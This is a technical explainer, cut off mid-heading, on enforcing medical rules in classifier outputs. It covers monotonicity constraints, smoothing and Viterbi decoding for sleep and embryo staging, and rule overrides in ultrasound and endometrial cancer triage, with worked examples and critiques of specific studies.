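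After Abbas and colleagues constrained the direction of seven features, this never happened. The AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer didn't) was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the constraints almost eliminated the effects of stage and carcinoma in situ, which became two of the least influential of the 18 features, and other features made up for the loss.

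Removing a misleading effect usually improves a model that predicts risk, but it could be dangerous in a dosing tool. If the records made small doses of propofol look harmful, a monotonic network could satisfy its constraint by ignoring the dose. An anaesthetist might then take the flat heatmap to mean that a larger dose carries no extra risk.

The constraint also applies only when all other inputs stay the same, so the effects of related inputs can offset it. The pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease as separate inputs. If the network lowers the risk for either, a typical patient with asthma may still get a low score. For this reason, Abbas and colleagues removed combined features that contained the tumour stage.

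A constraint also doesn't help with problems nobody has thought of. The 1990s researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found, perhaps in pregnant women. In the readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained later, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained these patterns too.

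### When the assumed direction is false

The same pneumonia data contain an effect for which a direction constraint would do harm. The risk of death was high at very low heart rates, from 10 to 30 beats per minute, and at very high ones, from 125 to 200. Suppose a developer assumes that a faster heart always means a higher risk and builds this into the network. Here is an invented group of 1,000 patients:

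| Heart rate | Patients | Real risk | Best prediction the constraint allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50 | 30% | 11% |
| Normal | 900 | 10% | 11% |
| Very high | 50 | 25% | 25% |

The network can't give patients with a dangerously slow heart a higher risk than patients with a normal heart rate, so the best it can do is give both groups their combined average. The patients with slow hearts then appear to have almost normal risk. Since they make up only 5% of the total, overall accuracy may hardly change.

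The mistake could have been even harder to notice in the real data. The hospital records used 0 for any heart rate that was normal or unmeasured, which was the case for 91% of patients. They contained no values between 40 and 120. Risk was therefore low at 0 and high at all other recorded values, which fits the false rule quite well. At a hospital that recorded a normal heart rate as 70, the constraint would force the network to rate 70 as at least as dangerous as 30.

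Constraining a feature's effect to the correct direction seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Vallon, Overman and colleagues surveyed five clinicians and chose nine features, such as age and tumour stage, for which an increase should never improve a prostate cancer patient's predicted chance of surviving ten years. With data on 85,432 patients, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.77 with or without the constraints. The constraints improved performance only when the researchers trained on 100 or 200 patients.

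Monotonicity constraints can reduce performance much more when their directions are wrong. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a study of models that predict loan defaults, deliberately reversed the constraints. Ranking performance fell about ten times as much as with the correct constraints, and calibration worsened about four times as much.

A large drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to re-examine a constraint, but it doesn't prove the constraint is wrong. The repaired pneumonia model would also look less accurate on records from the same hospitals, where patients with asthma died less often. Those records are a fair test of how well a model predicts deaths under the hospitals' usual care, but they are misleading if the model decides who gets that care.

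## Smoothing and constrained decoding after classification

Post-processing needs only the probabilities from a trained classifier, so a hospital can add it to a finished system without retraining. Some methods smooth the labels, while others search for the best sequence that a rule permits.

### Moving averages and voting

Majority voting replaces each label with the most common label in a short window around it. In the sequence N2, N2, Wake, N2, N2, the middle label becomes N2 whether the network gave Wake a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A moving average uses these probabilities. It averages each stage's probability over the window and then picks the stage with the highest average.

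Both methods tend to erase brief awakenings, so developers often add exceptions. Mikkelsen, Ebajemito and colleagues (2018), in *Machine‐learning‐derived sleep–wake staging from around‐the‐ear electroencephalogram*, averaged over five epochs but left unchanged every epoch that their classifier had originally labelled Wake. Van der Plas, Verbraecken and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies*, averaged over three epochs but left the probability of Wake or N1 unchanged if averaging would have cut it by a third or more, because a noise or a pause in breathing can wake someone suddenly.

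Neither method contains a rule about transitions, and smoothing can even create a violation. Suppose a network produces these probabilities for five epochs:

| Epoch | Wake | N1 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The raw labels are Wake, Wake, N1, REM, REM. With a three-epoch average, N1 falls to 0.30 in the middle epoch, while Wake and REM rise to 0.35 each. Whether the software then labels that epoch Wake or REM, the patient appears to go straight from Wake to REM. Van der Plas and colleagues' exception would prevent this, but Mikkelsen and colleagues' exception protects only Wake.

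### Minimum durations

Another simple method removes any run of labels too short to be believable. *Interpretable temporal fusion network of multi- and multi-class arrhythmia classification* (Kim, 2026) applies it to a network that labels every sample of a ten-second heart tracing. The software relabels any rhythm shorter than one second to match the rhythms before and after it, or the longer of the two if they differ.

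Kim tested the rule on recordings from 47 patients and calculated two F1 scores, which combine the share of real events found with the share of reported events that are real. The episode score is based on how many separate episodes the software gets right, and the duration score is based on how much time it classifies correctly.

| | Episode F1 | Duration F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the one-second rule | 49.6% | 96.60% |
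| With the one-second rule | 82.1% | 96.45% |

The network often inserted very short segments of another rhythm into an episode. A segment of a tenth of a second in a ten-second episode mislabels only 1% of the time, but it splits the episode into two and adds a false one between them. Removing these segments therefore greatly improves the episode count and hardly affects the duration score. Even with the rule in place, about 27% of the episodes that the software reported were false.

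The shortest arrhythmia in those recordings lasted 1.5 seconds, so this test could not show what happens to a real episode shorter than the limit. Another database in the thesis contains a 0.7-second episode of ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The rule would erase that episode even if the network had marked it perfectly.

Developers can also make the duration rule soft. *Duration-Aware World Models for Sleep Staging with Dwell-Time Constraints* (2026) compares hard and soft rules on 32 nights of sleep. With a soft rule, 11.3% of the runs were still shorter than the minimum. That may be too many for a developer who wants a guarantee, but some of those short runs may be real.

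### Choosing the best whole sequence

A rule about transitions involves two labels at once, and changing one of them to remove a violation can create another violation next to it. Constrained decoding avoids this by comparing whole sequences. Suppose the only banned move is from Wake to REM, all other moves are free, and the network produces these probabilities:

| Epoch | Wake | NREM | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
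| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

(NREM is the merged non-REM class.) The raw labels are Wake, REM, REM, which break the rule.

A simple program might go through the epochs in order and choose the most probable permitted label for each. It picks Wake for the first epoch. REM is now banned for the second, so it picks Wake again. REM is then banned for the third epoch too, although its probability is 0.80, and the program has to choose between Wake and NREM at 0.10 each. The doubtful first choice has therefore led the program to reject the most certain label of the three.

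The Viterbi algorithm doesn't commit itself so early. For each epoch and each stage, it stores the score of the best permitted sequence that ends there, which is the product of the probabilities so far:

| Best score for a sequence ending in | Wake | NREM | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.20 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.16 |

The value for REM in epoch 2 is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, because the sequence can't move from Wake to REM and REM has the higher score of the two remaining starting states. In epoch 3, the value for REM is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, the highest final score. The algorithm then traces the stored choices backwards and returns REM, REM, REM.

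If the patient was in REM throughout, decoding has corrected the first label. But if the patient went from Wake to REM, the raw labels were all correct and decoding has erased a real transition. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so no decoder that receives only these probabilities and this rule can distinguish them.

A night of 960 epochs, each assigned one of five stages, has about 10⁶⁷¹ possible sequences, but the algorithm needs only 25 comparisons per epoch, or about 24,000 in all.

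For soft rules, the decoder also multiplies by a number A for each transition. Using logarithms to turn the products into sums, it maximises

Σ ln p_t(y_t) + Σ ln A(y_(t−1), y_t)

where p_t(y_t) is the network's probability for label y_t in epoch t. A banned transition has A = 0, so its logarithm is minus infinity, and a discouraged one has a small positive A.

The entries of A can be set in several ways. Pan, Kuo and colleagues (2012), in *A transition-constrained discrete hidden Markov model for automatic sleep staging*, estimated them from training recordings and set to zero the transitions they considered impossible, including Wake to deep sleep. *LGFNet* (2026) counts transitions in the training labels and adds one to each count, so that transitions absent from those labels still get a small probability. *NanoSleep* (2026) learns a score for each transition during training.

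Pan and colleagues' decoder agreed with a human scorer on 85.3% of epochs. They compared this with earlier studies that used other recordings and sensors, so the result doesn't show how much the bans contributed. All 20 participants were healthy and about 21 years old. Smoothing the decoded labels brought no significant improvement, presumably because decoding had already removed most isolated errors.

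One of those isolated labels might mark a real awakening. *NanoSleep* presents the removal of a single Wake epoch from a long stretch of deep sleep as an example of its decoder working well, but Mikkelsen and colleagues wrote their exception to keep such epochs.

A transition table can also use the same evidence twice. Many sleep networks use neighbouring epochs to compute their probabilities, so a label that fits its neighbours already has a higher probability, and the table raises its score again. *LGFNet* multiplies the table's contribution by an adjustable weight, so developers can limit this effect.

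### What can run live

In the worked example, the evidence that changed the first label arrived in the third epoch. A bedside monitor has to display something before then. Most of these methods depend on later data:

| Correction | Later data it needs |
|---|---|
| Centred average over three epochs | 30 seconds |
| Centred average over five epochs | 1 minute |
| Kim's one-second rule | The rest of the ten-second window |
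| Viterbi decoding of a full recording | The rest of the recording |

Mikkelsen and colleagues also required ten consecutive epochs of sleep before accepting that a person had fallen asleep, so their software can confirm sleep onset only about five minutes after it happens. It can't identify the final awakening until the recording ends.

These delays don't matter for a sleep report that a doctor reads the next day, but they could make a seizure alarm useless.

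A live system can average over past epochs only, but it then shows every real change late. It can also run the forward half of the Viterbi algorithm and display the stage with the best score at each epoch. In the worked example, this produces Wake (0.55), then Wake (0.22), then REM (0.16). The screen shows a jump from Wake to REM, even though no sequence the decoder scored contains this banned transition. To prevent this, the software would have to revise labels it has already shown, delay the display, or keep showing the wrong stage.

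Excluding later data also removes information that a classifier can use. Van der Plas and colleagues' classifier receives estimates for the previous epoch, based on the recording up to that epoch, and for the next epoch, based on the recording from that epoch onwards. The estimates for the previous epoch accounted for 46% of the classifier's feature importance, a measure of how much each input helps it separate the stages, and those for the next epoch accounted for 36%.

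### Decoding embryo stages

Embryologists review time-lapse videos days after fertilisation, so decoders for embryo stages can use the full recording. The three systems below forbid any return to an earlier stage. For example, Liu and colleagues' program adds each frame's loss for a given stage to the lowest total loss of any sequence that has reached that stage or an earlier one. It then works backwards from the last frame, as the Viterbi algorithm does.

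Lukyanenko, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Stage Classification of Embryos Using Two-Stream Neural Network*, tested decoding on human embryos too. In all three studies, it improved the accuracy of a network that classifies each frame separately:

| Study | Accuracy without decoding | Accuracy with decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Lau and colleagues | 83.7% | 85.5% or 86.3% |
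| Lukyanenko and colleagues | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Lau and colleagues report two results, one for each definition of the best sequence they tried. The first maximises the probability of the labels. The second minimises the expected distance from the true stage, so calling a four-cell embryo three-celled is a smaller error than calling it two-celled. If a frame has probabilities of 0.40 for two cells, 0.25 for three and 0.35 for four, two cells scores best under the first definition. Three cells, though least probable, scores best under the second because it is at most one stage from the truth. The second method was more accurate in their test.

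The gain from decoding can shrink when the network already uses neighbouring frames. In Liu and colleagues' study, decoding added 2.3 points to the plain network but only 0.1 to one that combined information from 15 frames. Lau and colleagues still gained about 2 points from decoding after adding a recurrent network, which processes frames in sequence.

Lukyanenko and colleagues also included the decoder in training. Their joint system adds a second network that takes two consecutive frames and estimates whether the stage has changed. Accuracy on the human embryos rose from 80.0% with decoding alone to 80.6%. This 0.6-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs (0.7 points), and it may come from the second network rather than from joint training.

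Overall accuracy can conceal large losses on rare stages. Lukyanenko and colleagues also compared a plain network with AutoIVF, an earlier method that uses decoding, on videos of mouse embryos:

| | Plain network | AutoIVF |
|---|---|---|
| All frames | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| Five cells | 25.1% | 4.3% |
| Six cells | 15.8% | 33.5% |
| Seven cells | 26.5% | 50.8% |
| Eight cells | 30.4% | 6.2% |

AutoIVF was much more accurate overall, but it missed nearly all the five-cell and eight-cell frames. Decoding could cause this pattern. If a network recognises five cells in only one frame out of four, its correct labels are scattered among frames it labels as four-cell. The decoder can't go from five cells back to four, so it has to extend the scattered labels or remove them, and a rare stage may gain many labels or lose almost all of them.

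However, AutoIVF also uses a different training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder, and there were only ten test videos. The ban on going backwards can't be the whole explanation either, because Lukyanenko and colleagues' joint system enforces the same ban and was right on only 35.1% of five-cell frames and 29% of eight-cell frames.

Liu and colleagues found that, in human embryos, decoding improved accuracy at every stage except the three-cell stage, which was the rarest and which the network had classified with only 16% accuracy. They suggest that the network had too few examples of this stage to learn from, and that some embryos divide abnormally at that point.

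Lukyanenko and colleagues' test may also understate the harm from banning reverse cleavage. They removed frames labelled as degenerate embryos to focus on steady development, so their data fit the rule better than a clinic's would.

### StageGuard's decoder

An ordinary transition table does not record how long the patient has been in the current stage. The decoder in StageGuard, by Wang and colleagues, adds a counter to each state, so a state might be "REM for the third epoch in a row". The counter stops at ten, so three stages become 30 states, and the Viterbi algorithm runs on those.

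At each epoch, the decoder has two options:

1. It can stay in the same stage, which costs nothing and raises the counter by one.
2. It can change stage, but only if the counter has reached that stage's minimum. The counter then returns to one, and the decoder multiplies the score by the A for that transition.

For ordinary transitions, A is the frequency in the training labels, such as 0.130 for NREM to REM in people. For the two discouraged transitions, A is 0.001. The minimum durations in people are two epochs for NREM and REM and one for Wake. StageGuard also penalizes flip-flopping by multiplying the score by about 0.14 when the decoder returns to a stage it left within the last few epochs.

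The transition rule is therefore soft, but the duration rule is hard. If a patient dozes off for one epoch and wakes again, the decoder can't label that epoch as sleep, however clear the signal is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum durations can remove real brief events.

They also say that a rare transition will survive if the evidence for it is overwhelming. The amount of evidence needed depends on the surrounding epochs. Suppose Wake leads directly into REM, and both periods are long and clear. To avoid the discouraged transition, the decoder has to label two epochs as NREM, and the two ordinary transitions multiply the score by 0.113 × 0.130, or about 0.015. The direct transition multiplies it by 0.001. The decoder therefore keeps the direct transition if the network scores the true labels above NREM by a factor of more than about 15 over the two epochs combined, or roughly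 4 in each.

A single epoch of Wake in the middle of REM is much harder to keep. The decoder can relabel that epoch REM and avoid both transitions with no penalty, whereas keeping it multiplies the score by 0.097 for REM to Wake, 0.001 for Wake to REM and 0.14 for flip-flopping. The network would have to assign Wake about 76,000 times the probability of REM for the label to survive. The decoder will therefore almost always erase these brief awakenings, even though they are an ordinary part of healthy sleep.

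When a sensor comes loose, StageGuard also moves the network's stage probabilities towards equal values. The decoder then relies mainly on the neighbouring epochs, so a burst of noise is less likely to produce a run of confident but false labels.

The next table shows accuracy and then the violation rate for two of the six networks, with and without the full system, which includes the penalty that Wang and colleagues add during training.

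| Classifier | Mice, brain and muscle signals | People, heart and breathing signals | People, contactless radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccuSleep | 89.3% / 8.7% | 76.8% / 8.1% | 68.4% / 12.3% |
| AccuSleep with StageGuard | 91.0% / 0.6% | 80.5% / 0.5% | 73.2% / 0.8% |
| U-Sleep | 91.6% / 3.8% | 80.8% / 3.6% | 73.4% / 6.7% |
| U-Sleep with StageGuard | 92.2% / 0.2% | 82.6% / 0.1% | 77.0% / 0.3% |

The violation rate fell to between 0.1 and 0.8% across all six networks, and the fragmentation index fell by more than half. Accuracy improved most on the radar recordings, where the networks had been least accurate and neighbouring epochs could add the most information.

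A fourth dataset came from wrist movement sensors, which distinguish only sleep from wakefulness. Across all four datasets, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of network and dataset and fell by 0.1 points in the other two.

The wrist data have only two classes, so no transitions are discouraged, the training penalty is zero, and any improvement must come from the decoder's other parts. Five of the six networks still gained between 2.1 and 3.3 points. Much of StageGuard's benefit may therefore come from removing short runs and discouraging changes of any kind, rather than from a rule about REM.

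The experiment in which Wang and colleagues added one part at a time, using U-Sleep and the mice, supports this:

| Configuration | Violation rate | Fragmentation index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep with the training penalty | 1.4% | 0.10 | 91.9% |
| Plus transition costs in the decoder | 0.4% | 0.08 | 91.8% |
| Plus minimum durations and the flip-flop penalty | 0.2% | 0.05 | 92.2% |

The transition costs removed more than two-thirds of the remaining violations without improving accuracy. The duration rules then removed few violations but raised accuracy by 0.4 points, about equal to the standard deviation across the mice. When Wang and colleagues doubled the minimum durations, accuracy fell to 90.8%.

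Every network tested with the decoder had also been trained with the penalty, so the table doesn't show what the decoder would do for a network trained without the penalty. A hospital that buys a finished classifier would be adding the decoder to that kind of network.

### When a soft rule helps

Correcting a model's rule violations after classification is easy to justify if the true labels always obey the rule. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that this correction reduces the model's expected error, whereas a penalty during training can bias the model. But if a medical rule has real exceptions, some corrections replace a right answer with a wrong one.

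It's possible to calculate how common the exceptions can be before a soft rule does more harm than good. Suppose a classifier gives a probability to every possible pair of consecutive labels. Let v be the total probability that it gives to pairs that break the rule. A soft rule multiplies the probability of each of these pairs by w, a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software divides them all by their new total:

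Z = 1 − v + wv

If the true pair obeys the rule, its probability rises from p to p/Z, because Z is less than 1, and the log loss falls by −ln Z. If the true pair breaks the rule, its probability becomes wp/Z, and the log loss changes by ln(1/w) + ln Z. When w is small, the increase of ln(1/w) is much larger than the reduction of −ln Z.

Let ε be the share of true pairs that break the rule. Every pair brings the gain, and a share ε of them brings the cost, so the rule lowers the average log loss when

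mean of (−ln Z) > ε × ln(1/w)

For example, if v is 0.04 for every pair and w is 0.01, then Z is 0.9604 and −ln Z is 0.0404. The penalty for each real exception is ln 100, or 4.605. Dividing 0.0404 by 4.605 gives a break-even ε of about 0.9%. The rule helps if fewer than about 0.9% of the true pairs break it, and does harm if more do.

The stronger the rule, the rarer the exceptions have to be:

| w | Break-even share of real exceptions when v = 0.04 |
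|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% |
| 0 (a hard rule) | 0% |

The break-even share is always below v, so a soft rule can help only when the classifier predicts more violations than occur. Even when violations are rare, any w below 1 worsens the log loss of a classifier that already gives them the correct total probability.

When v is the same for every pair, the best w is the one that reduces the predicted share of violations to the true share:

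w = ε(1 − v) / (v(1 − ε))

With v at 0.04 and ε at 0.01, the best w is 0.24, a much gentler rule than 0.01.

These figures make the uncertainty about StageGuard's expert violation rate important. In the mice, U-Sleep's labels broke the rules in 3.8% of pairs. Suppose that v, which is computed from the probabilities rather than the labels, was also about 4%. If the true rate is 0.7%, as the mouse labels imply, a w of 0.01 would help and a w of 0.001 would do slight harm. If it is 2.1%, as Wang and colleagues report for experts, both would do harm. StageGuard's own penalty of 0.001 is not exactly a w, because the decoder also penalizes ordinary transitions.

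In real recordings, v varies from pair to pair, so the condition uses a mean. If v is 0.8 in 5% of pairs and zero in the rest, its average is still 0.04, but with w at 0.01 the break-even share rises to 1.7%. Developers can calculate both sides of the condition on recordings that experts have labelled, but the result applies only to similar patients. A rule that helps in a general sleep laboratory may do harm in a clinic where ε is several times higher.

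The calculation gives probabilities, but a hypnogram shows only one sequence. In the three-epoch example, Wake, REM, REM has a raw score of 0.22 and REM, REM, REM has 0.16. Any w below 0.73 reverses their order. With a mild w of 0.5, the probabilities are 16% for Wake, REM, REM and 23% for REM, REM, REM. The person reading the hypnogram sees three epochs of REM and no sign that the patient may have been awake in the first.

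## Learned correction layers and rule overrides

A decoder uses only the network's probabilities and a table of transitions, so it can't detect that a particular network often mistakes quiet wakefulness for REM. A second model can learn this pattern if developers train it on the first network's mistakes. An override rule needs no training and replaces the classifier's answer with a fixed one whenever a stated condition is true.

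Learned correction layers and rule overrides both change the final label. A learned layer may improve accuracy without enforcing any medical rule, while an override enforces its rule even when the resulting label is wrong.

### A layer that learns to relabel

Zhu and colleagues add a small network, which they call a rule-based reinforcement learning layer, to a finished classifier whose weights no longer change. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each one, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. For each epoch of sleep, the layer receives:

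- the classifier's label
- the numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer, which summarise the signal
- the label that the correction layer itself gave to the previous epoch

Its action is to output a label, either the classifier's or a different one. The reward depends on the expert's label and on a list of banned transitions:

| Classifier's label | Layer's output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
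| Wrong | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Unchanged | 0 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | −1 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label, permitted after the previous output | −2 |
| Correct | Changed to a wrong label, permitted after the previous output | −3 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label, banned after the previous output | −4 |

The equation leaves out one case, where the layer changes a correct label to a banned one, but the text assigns −4 to any output that is both wrong and impossible.

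Suppose the layer's previous output was Wake, and the classifier labels the current epoch REM but the expert labelled it N1. Changing the label to N1 scores 1. Changing it to N2, which the list permits after Wake, scores −2, and changing it to N3, which the list bans, scores −4. Leaving it at REM scores −1, although Wake to REM is the paper's main example of an impossible transition. The layer therefore scores higher by keeping a wrong label that creates an impossible transition than by changing it to a wrong label that creates a permitted one.

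The layer also loses no reward when a correct output breaks a rule. If the expert had labelled the epoch REM, leaving the output unchanged would earn 0, the highest reward possible for that epoch.

The list of banned transitions is a soft rule that matters only when the layer changes a label and may be wrong. It doesn't apply to errors the layer leaves in place. Suppose the classifier's label has a 10% chance of being right. Counting only the immediate reward, changing it to a permitted label is worthwhile if the new label has more than a 40% chance of being right. For a banned label, the threshold is 62%.

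Zhu and colleagues train the layer by running it through each recording and sampling labels from its output probabilities. Occasionally the layer samples uniformly from all labels instead, so that training includes corrections it would otherwise not make. Training then raises the probability of labels that led to more reward over the rest of the recording than a second small network had predicted. A separate penalty discourages any label change between consecutive epochs, whether or not the change is on the list.

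On a new patient, the layer has no expert labels or reward. It applies what it has learned, and nothing stops it from producing a banned transition.

### Results for sleep and seizures

Zhu and colleagues tested the layer on data from 5,793 people in the Sleep Heart Health Study. No person's data appeared in both the training and test groups. The base classifier, FC-Attention, labels each epoch separately, while SleepFormer processes many epochs together.

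| System | Cohen's kappa | F1 for N1 | F1 for REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attention | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| SleepFormer | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FC-Attention combined with SleepFormer | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| FC-Attention with the correction layer | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

A kappa of 0.88 is higher than the 0.82 reached by the best of the four recent systems that *Hypnos* compares on the same study. Zhu and colleagues also say that about 97% of the final labels were correct, but this can't refer to the same test. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the share of each stage correctly identified, which was 97% for Wake, 58% for N1 and 90 to 94% for the others, so it must be below 97%. The 97% may come from the training recordings. The fall in rule violations may also come partly from them, because the paper reports this result for the entire dataset.

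The seizure experiment used recordings from 22 patients in the CHB-MIT collection and defined the preictal state as the five minutes before a seizure. Its reward was also simpler. A wrong output earns −1 if the transition is permitted and −2 if it is banned, regardless of the classifier's label, so this version does penalize keeping an impossible error more heavily.

They compared the layer with two other corrections. One is a vote over a five-second window. The other is *ScoreNet* (Boonyakitanont, Lek-uthai and Songsiri, 2020), a second neural network that takes a detector's output and works out when each seizure starts and stops. The last column in the table shows normalized mutual information, which measures how well the predicted division of the recording matches the experts'.

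| System | Accuracy | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier (DCRNN) | 0.939 | 0.865 |
| With voting | 0.882 | 0.897 |
| With ScoreNet | 0.868 | 0.842 |
| With the correction layer | 0.981 | 0.979 |

Surprisingly, both alternatives reduced accuracy. Most of the states in these data last for minutes, so a five-second vote should change few labels except near the boundaries. The original voting method uses a threshold chosen for each patient, and a badly chosen threshold could explain the loss. ScoreNet did much better in its developers' own tests on the same collection, where Boonyakitanont and colleagues report that it raised the F1 score for seizure detection to 70.15% and reduced false alarms to 0.05 per hour. They designed it to separate seizures from everything else, so it may not suit a task with a preictal class.

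Post-processing had a more ordinary effect in *MR-EEGWaveNet* (2025), a study of seizure detection in long recordings. For most of the networks tested, it improved precision, raised specificity by about 2 to 3%, and slightly reduced recall. For one network, which used shorter windows, recall fell by about 12%. The layer's lead over voting and ScoreNet in the table is probably due as much to how those two were set up as to the layer itself.

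The seizure result has two other weaknesses. The gain of 0.042 is about half the reported spread in the base classifier's accuracy (±0.08). Zhu and colleagues also don't say whether they kept each patient's data in one group when they split it into 70% for training, 25% for testing and 5% for validation. If they didn't, neighbouring seconds of the same seizure could appear in both training and testing, which would make the test much too easy. EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms* cites several studies of how splitting the data affects published results.

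### Did the rules cause the improvement?

Zhu and colleagues' graphs show accuracy rising as violations fall. They conclude that the layer improves accuracy by reducing impossible predictions, but any layer that corrects wrong labels will also remove violations, because a wrong label in the middle of a steady run often creates one.

The layer has at least three other sources of improvement, the most important of which is the expert labels. The reward depends on whether each output is correct according to these labels, so the layer is partly a second classifier trained on the same kind of labels as the first. Consistent with this, the layer improved even a copy of the base classifier trained for only one pass through the data.

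The layer also adds context by giving FC-Attention the previous label; FC-Attention otherwise has no information about neighbouring epochs. Combining FC-Attention with SleepFormer, which learns context without a list of banned transitions, raises kappa from 0.80 to 0.85, leaving only 0.03 of the layer's 0.08 gain. The third source of the gain is the penalty on changing labels, which smooths the hypnogram.

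The list of banned transitions is a reason to doubt that the rules helped much. It includes several that healthy people make every night, such as the most common way out of REM, so a layer that applied the list strictly would mislabel some epochs around each of them. The layer can still reach high accuracy on real recordings because the reward permits a banned transition wherever the expert labeled one.

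Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a run without the rule. Such a run would be easy, because changing the −4 in the reward to −2 or −3, depending on whether the classifier was right, removes the list's influence and changes nothing else. A second control could train the same small network on the same inputs with ordinary cross-entropy. If that also reached 0.88, neither the rules nor reinforcement learning would be needed to explain the result. Without these controls, the sleep result is good evidence that a second trained model can improve a weak first one, but very little evidence about the effect of the rules.

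### Text patterns in ultrasound triage

An override rule is much easier to study, because developers can count how many outputs it changed and look at each one. Ülgen, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, did this with 394 Turkish reports on lumps and swellings. Doctors had sorted the reports into green (nothing significant), yellow (not urgent) and red (urgent or possibly urgent, such as an abscess or a suspected cancer). The researchers trained BERT, a language network, to do the same, and then added two sets of text patterns:

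1. If the report contains a phrase such as "no mass seen" or "no lesion detected", the output becomes green.
2. Otherwise, if it contains an urgent term such as "hematoma" or "abscess", the output becomes red.
3. Otherwise, the network's label stands.

The first rule takes precedence, to prevent false alarms on reports with no abnormal findings. But an invented report that reads "No solid mass seen. Large hematoma in the calf." matches both patterns and becomes green. Reversing the order would fix this case, but "No mass seen, no hematoma" would then wrongly become red. Neither order works, because the patterns don't record which finding the word "no" applies to.

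On the 40 test reports, the patterns changed five outputs, and accuracy fell from 92.5% (37 correct) to 85% (34 correct). Three or four of the five changes must therefore have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The errors moved mainly from yellow to red.

The urgent patterns could not help on this test, because the network had already found all seven urgent reports. It missed some on other data, including two of the six urgent reports in a separate set of 39 from 2022, but Ülgen and colleagues don't report how the patterns performed there. Five changes are too few to show whether such rules are generally harmful. Accuracy also treats a false alarm and a missed abscess as equally bad, which a clinic might not.

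They also tried a softer version, which counts the phrases for each colour and adds twice that count to the network's internal score for the colour, so each phrase multiplies the odds by about 7. Where phrases overlap, red takes precedence over yellow and green, the opposite of the override's preference. This version found only five of the seven urgent reports. Counting phrases could cause such misses, since a report with one urgent phrase and two non-urgent ones gets a bigger increase for yellow than for red. The researchers left both versions out of their final system.

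### Decisive markers in endometrial cancer

Overrides make more sense when doctors already give one finding priority over the rest. Doctors divide endometrial cancer, which begins in the lining of the womb, into low, intermediate, high-intermediate and high risk. Cancers with a particular mutation in the gene POLE have a good prognosis even if the cells look aggressive under the microscope. A network that combines images and genetic data may still classify these cancers as high risk, because few training patients have the mutation and an aggressive appearance is usually a bad sign.

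Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EndoGov*, separate finding the evidence from making the decision. One module extracts features from the tissue image, another determines the molecular type, and a third reads the stage and other clinical data. The software then compares their reports with 12 rules compiled from treatment guidelines. Seven are hard rules, and the one with the lowest priority number wins:

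| Priority | Condition | Risk class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 (a protein that normally suppresses tumours) | High |
| 2, as an exception | Abnormal p53, stage IA, no growth into the muscle of the womb | High-intermediate |
| 3 | Faulty DNA mismatch repair, stage II or above | High-intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or above | High |
| 4 | One of three aggressive cell types | High |
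| 4 | Stage IVB | High |

If no hard rule applies, the software uses a table from the guidelines. GPT-4o, a language model, helps with unclear cases, but it can't change a result set by a hard rule.

The main test used 541 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American research collection. The next table gives violations as the share of patients whose final class contradicts the rule, among those with a recognised decisive finding.

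| System | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network (TransMME) | 90.4% | 6.4% |
| Rules and guideline table only | 80.0% | 0.9% |
| Hard rules, with logistic regression for the other patients | 88.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with the rules applied afterwards | 52.9% | 0% |
| EndoGov | 94.3% | 0.9% |

Adding the rules to GPT-4o removed every violation but still left almost half the patients in the wrong class, because the rules only help the patients they cover. For the same reason, most of EndoGov's advantage over the simpler rule-based systems comes from patients without a decisive marker. Replacing GPT-4o with each of two other language models lowered accuracy to 88.2% and 79.1% but didn't change the violation rate.

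Dai and colleagues argue that applying rules inside the decision process is better than adding them to a finished classifier, because it records how the software reached its answer. But both controls with no violations are simpler than EndoGov, and one of them applies its rules at the end. Developers could also keep a detailed record with that design.

The accuracy figures favour any system that contains the rules, because the reference labels probably come from the same guidelines. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this for a second test, on 95 patients from another collection, and describe the risk classes in the main test as the result of "guideline mapping". Survival is a more independent check. Patients whom EndoGov classed as high-risk died at about seven times the rate of those it classed as low-risk, although with only 90 deaths, the plausible range is 3 to 18 times. The paper doesn't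 report the same analysis for the ordinary networks, so it isn't clear whether the rules predict survival better than those networks do.

### Certain execution and a readable record

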